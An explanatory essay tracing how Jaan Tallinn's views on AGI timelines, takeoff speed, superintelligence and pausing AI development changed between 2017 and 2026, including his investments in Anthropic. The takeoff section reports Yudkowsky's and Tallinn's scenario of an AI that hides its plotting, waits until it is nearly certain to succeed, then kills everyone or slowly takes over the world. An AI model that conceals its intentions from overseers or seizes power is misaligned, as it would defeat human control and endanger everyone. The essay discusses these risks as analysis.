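Tallinn still thinks people are on course to build superintelligence, but he now expects it much sooner and wants much more done about it. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably more than 20 years away and that governments should get ready to regulate it. In December 2026 he told the BBC that the training of new AI models should stop.

### Will it happen, and when?

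In a 2019 Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, Tallinn put his median date for AGI somewhere in the 2040s, provided no other disaster came first. He called this "kind of Kurzweilian", after his fellow panellist Ray Kurzweil. He put the chance of AGI within ten years at more than 1 per cent. He didn't know whether deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, would be enough, because people he respected disagreed about it. But he thought developers might build AGI without understanding what they had made. Evolution had produced human intelligence by applying a huge amount of computation to a simple procedure, and he thought AI companies might "pull an evolution".

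By spring 2024, Tallinn expected AGI sooner. On the podcast Manifold, he and the host, physicist Steve Hsu, agreed that it could be years away instead of decades. Tallinn said AI already met the less demanding definitions of AGI and could pass a reasonable version of the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. He thought people were "moving the goalposts", much as Kurzweil had predicted on the panel. He saw long-term planning as the main missing ability.

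When he returned to Manifold in April 2026, he said AGI was "probably years, not decades" away. The 2040s were still 14 to 23 years off, so he had brought the date forward. He would now bet, if he had to, that transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) would be enough. He wasn't 90 per cent sure of any of this. On dates he mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a scenario report he had supported, so his forecast adds little independent evidence to the report's.

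Tallinn's "yes" to whether superintelligence will happen has become more conditional. In 2026 he said that companies could probably have made money from cloning humans, but people largely chose not to. He also credited deliberate effort with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. His position is close to Harris's answer on the panel, except that Harris mentioned catastrophes, while Tallinn hopes people will decide against superintelligence. Tallinn may already have thought this in 2017 but had no room to say so in a one-word answer.

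### How fast would it be?

Tallinn wrote about takeoff in most detail in September 2021, when he commented on a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. As he summarised it, Yudkowsky's view was that the space of possible minds contains a pit. In this picture, a system that gets close enough to the edge falls in, improves itself far beyond human level and could transform the solar system within days. Either self-improvement or an ordinary training run that was bigger than the last could push it over the edge.

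Tallinn doubted that the edge could be extremely sharp, because human genes produce minds that are right at the edge but haven't fallen in. He presumably thought evolution would be unlikely to stop so precisely at a sharp one. He also gave some probability to a slow disaster. DeepMind's Go program played to maximise its chance of winning, not to win quickly, and an AI taking over the world might also move slowly if that made success more likely.

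Yudkowsky replied that the first AI would have a good reason to kill people early, because they could still build a rival. It might wait until it was almost certain to succeed, but it would hide until then, and people would notice nothing until everybody died within seconds. Tallinn admitted he had overlooked the threat from a rival AI. He saw no obvious flaw in the rest of the scenario, though he wanted somebody to challenge it. He was most curious about when a system that had been plotting openly would learn to hide its plotting, since he could easily imagine existing kinds of models plotting openly.

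If Yudkowsky is right, the panel's choice between days and years matters less than it seemed to, because a three-year takeoff gives people time to respond only if they can see it happening.

By 2026 Tallinn was talking less about superintelligence and more about *self-sustaining AI*, meaning AI that can maintain and improve itself without human help. He compared it to COVID, which people couldn't unplug. Self-sustaining AI is a lower bar than superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a virus isn't intelligent at all. Tallinn had already told Palladium that an AI might not need to be fully general to take over the world.

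Tallinn asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, including the chief executive's, and then continues to develop AI with nobody working there. In a related scenario, the economy gradually turns to serving AIs, until data centres outbid farms for land. He thought the details of that scenario were unlikely, since each added step makes a prediction less probable. He also left open a faster route, in which software in a data centre improves itself without needing new chips. So he still hasn't committed to a timescale of days or years.

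### Would he like it to happen?

Palladium's interview gives some indirect evidence of how Tallinn might have answered this in 2017. He recalled giving a talk at Asilomar, evidently the one before the panel, on what he called *preference discovery*. Companies and governments use AI for whatever brings them money or power, but Tallinn wanted researchers to use it to work out what people actually want, so that they could design better incentives. His example, from a draft of Russell's new book, was that radicalised people are more likely to click on advertisements, so Facebook's software may have been changing its users to suit the advertisements, as well as choosing what to show them. Since the talk was about directing AI better, he probably didn't answer with a flat "no" when Tegmark then asked whether he would like superintelligence.

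His later position is clearer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Statement has more than 134,000 signatures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a blog post from soon after the launch, lists Russell among the ten names at the top, but not Tallinn. The 2026 interview is better evidence of his support. Speaking for the institute, he called the Statement one of two open letters that "we have initiated". Somebody who said "it's complicated" in 2017 could support the Statement, because it gives conditions for lifting the ban.

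In April 2026, Tallinn was less enthusiastic about going ahead, even at a later date. He thought a good future would mean slowing down a lot and using the AI tools that already exist. He noted that Bostrom seemed to have started worrying about whether humanity would fulfil a responsibility to create something greater than itself. Tallinn didn't want to dismiss this worry completely, but he thought it was mostly misguided, because a grand future should still be good by human standards. He had grown up in the Soviet Union and distrusted lofty abstractions. He also recalled a fairly well-known AI researcher telling him not to worry, because humans are a "disposable species".

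Tallinn avoids giving a probability of disaster because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say that if he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". His estimate is presumably somewhat lower than that, unless he thinks his work makes no difference.

### Can anyone slow it down?

On the panel, Bostrom and Hassabis hoped that the leading developers might pause near the end. Tallinn has come to rely on governments, and he has backed stronger measures over time:

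| Date | Measure | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power, without doing it yet | None |
| March 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| April 2023 | Limit the computing power allowed for training new models | Open-ended |
| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until the two conditions are met |
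| December 2026 | Stop training new models but keep using existing ones | Until people can proceed more carefully |

Tallinn chose computing power because it is hard to hide. An algorithm can spread as a file, but satellites can spot a large data centre and the electricity it uses. He told Palladium that governments could regulate computing power like nuclear materials if AI began to get out of hand. More computing power also speeds up human researchers. A sceptic at DeepMind had once told him AGI must be 300 years away because experiments took a week to return results, but had since dropped that estimate.

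This approach has weaknesses. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) objects that dangerous AI may soon need only a laptop, and Tallinn said in 2024 that human-comparable minds now fit on a USB stick. This mainly makes it harder to control finished models, because training the most advanced ones still takes data centres. A limit on training can also be too high. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a limit at that level would have allowed them. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve.

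The Future of Life Institute's other open letter, from March 2023, called for a pause in the AI race. Tallinn signed it, as did Musk and Russell, according to IET's *Experts call for a pause on out of control AI race*. Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023) reproduces the opening, which quotes the Asilomar principle on the importance of advanced AI and says that nobody was following it. Two months later, Tallinn and Selman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

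Nobody paused. Tallinn explained in 2026 that the institute had debated the six-month limit internally and included it partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. This sounds a little convenient in hindsight. Semafor found him disappointed in April 2023 that Anthropic and other companies he had funded hadn't signed, so he seems to have hoped for some voluntary support. (Anthropic said it doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy.)

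Tallinn explained the companies' behaviour by saying that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race. He said Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind, then stop and use the lead to make AI safer, which is very close to what Bostrom recommended on the panel. Tallinn thought the plan had failed because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI emerged and stayed close behind, as people and ideas moved between companies. But he saw Anthropic's decision in spring 2026 to hold back its Mythos model as the first serious case of a company restraining itself.

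In the BBC interview of December 2026, Tallinn said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under human control. He argued that AI capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and said "that process needs to stop". Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) also reports his fear that models could start improving themselves without human intervention. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, but said no government had realised what was coming.

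### Why did he invest in AI companies?

An obvious objection to Tallinn's position is that he helped start the AI race he wants governments to stop. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first major funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, puts his reported stake in Anthropic at about $18 billion.

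Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" and to have a voice in them. When Anthropic began, he welcomed a new company focused on safety but had doubts because it was also "proliferation". By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious AI company he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

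On Manifold in 2024, Tallinn said that he tries not to accelerate AI companies and is always a small investor. That is hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first funding round. His account of why Hassabis's plan failed is also awkward for him, because Anthropic was one of the competitors that ruined it.

Tallinn gave a fuller defence in a later online exchange about Anthropic's early investors. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. They would have kept the profits, whereas he spends his on AI safety. His investments also pay best if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work most needs money. He accepted that the criticism is fair if it is aimed at a policy for everyone in his position rather than at his decision alone. The cryptographer Wei Dai had turned down a chance to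 invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly to avoid becoming biased. Tallinn said the signal had worried him too, but it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

The argument about profits is stronger than the one about having a voice. If Anthropic could easily have found other investors, it had little reason to do what Tallinn wanted. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. In 2026 he said he couldn't make any of the companies do something it didn't want to. He had no direct part in the Mythos decision.

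But Tallinn admitted that his policy works badly if AGI comes very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell and the profits may arrive too late. This should now be less of a problem, as Anthropic is publicly traded and due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December.

The BBC also mentioned critics who see the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and others who consider dire predictions a form of advertising. A moratorium that left existing models on sale would protect Anthropic from new competitors. But it would also stop the progress that the company's shareholders are paying for, so Tallinn is probably arguing against his own financial interest.

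### The panel's questions in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, updated its timelines in November 2026 and gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Tallinn was deferring to this group in April, so he has probably shortened his own forecast too.

Some people who expected a gradual takeoff are also more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. According to the article, he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He could still be right that progress is gradual, since a gradual process can reach a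 dangerous point.

Two of Tallinn's fellow panellists, Musk and Hassabis, have moved closer to his view on slowing down. Axios's "AI leaders beg" reported in December that they had backed a call for a slowdown made in September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Tallinn doubts that companies can slow down without governments. In 2019 he told Palladium that if only ten years were left, it would be "pretty much hopeless to try to get governments up to speed". He now thinks there may be less time than that, but he is asking governments to act because he no longer expects the companies to stop by themselves.
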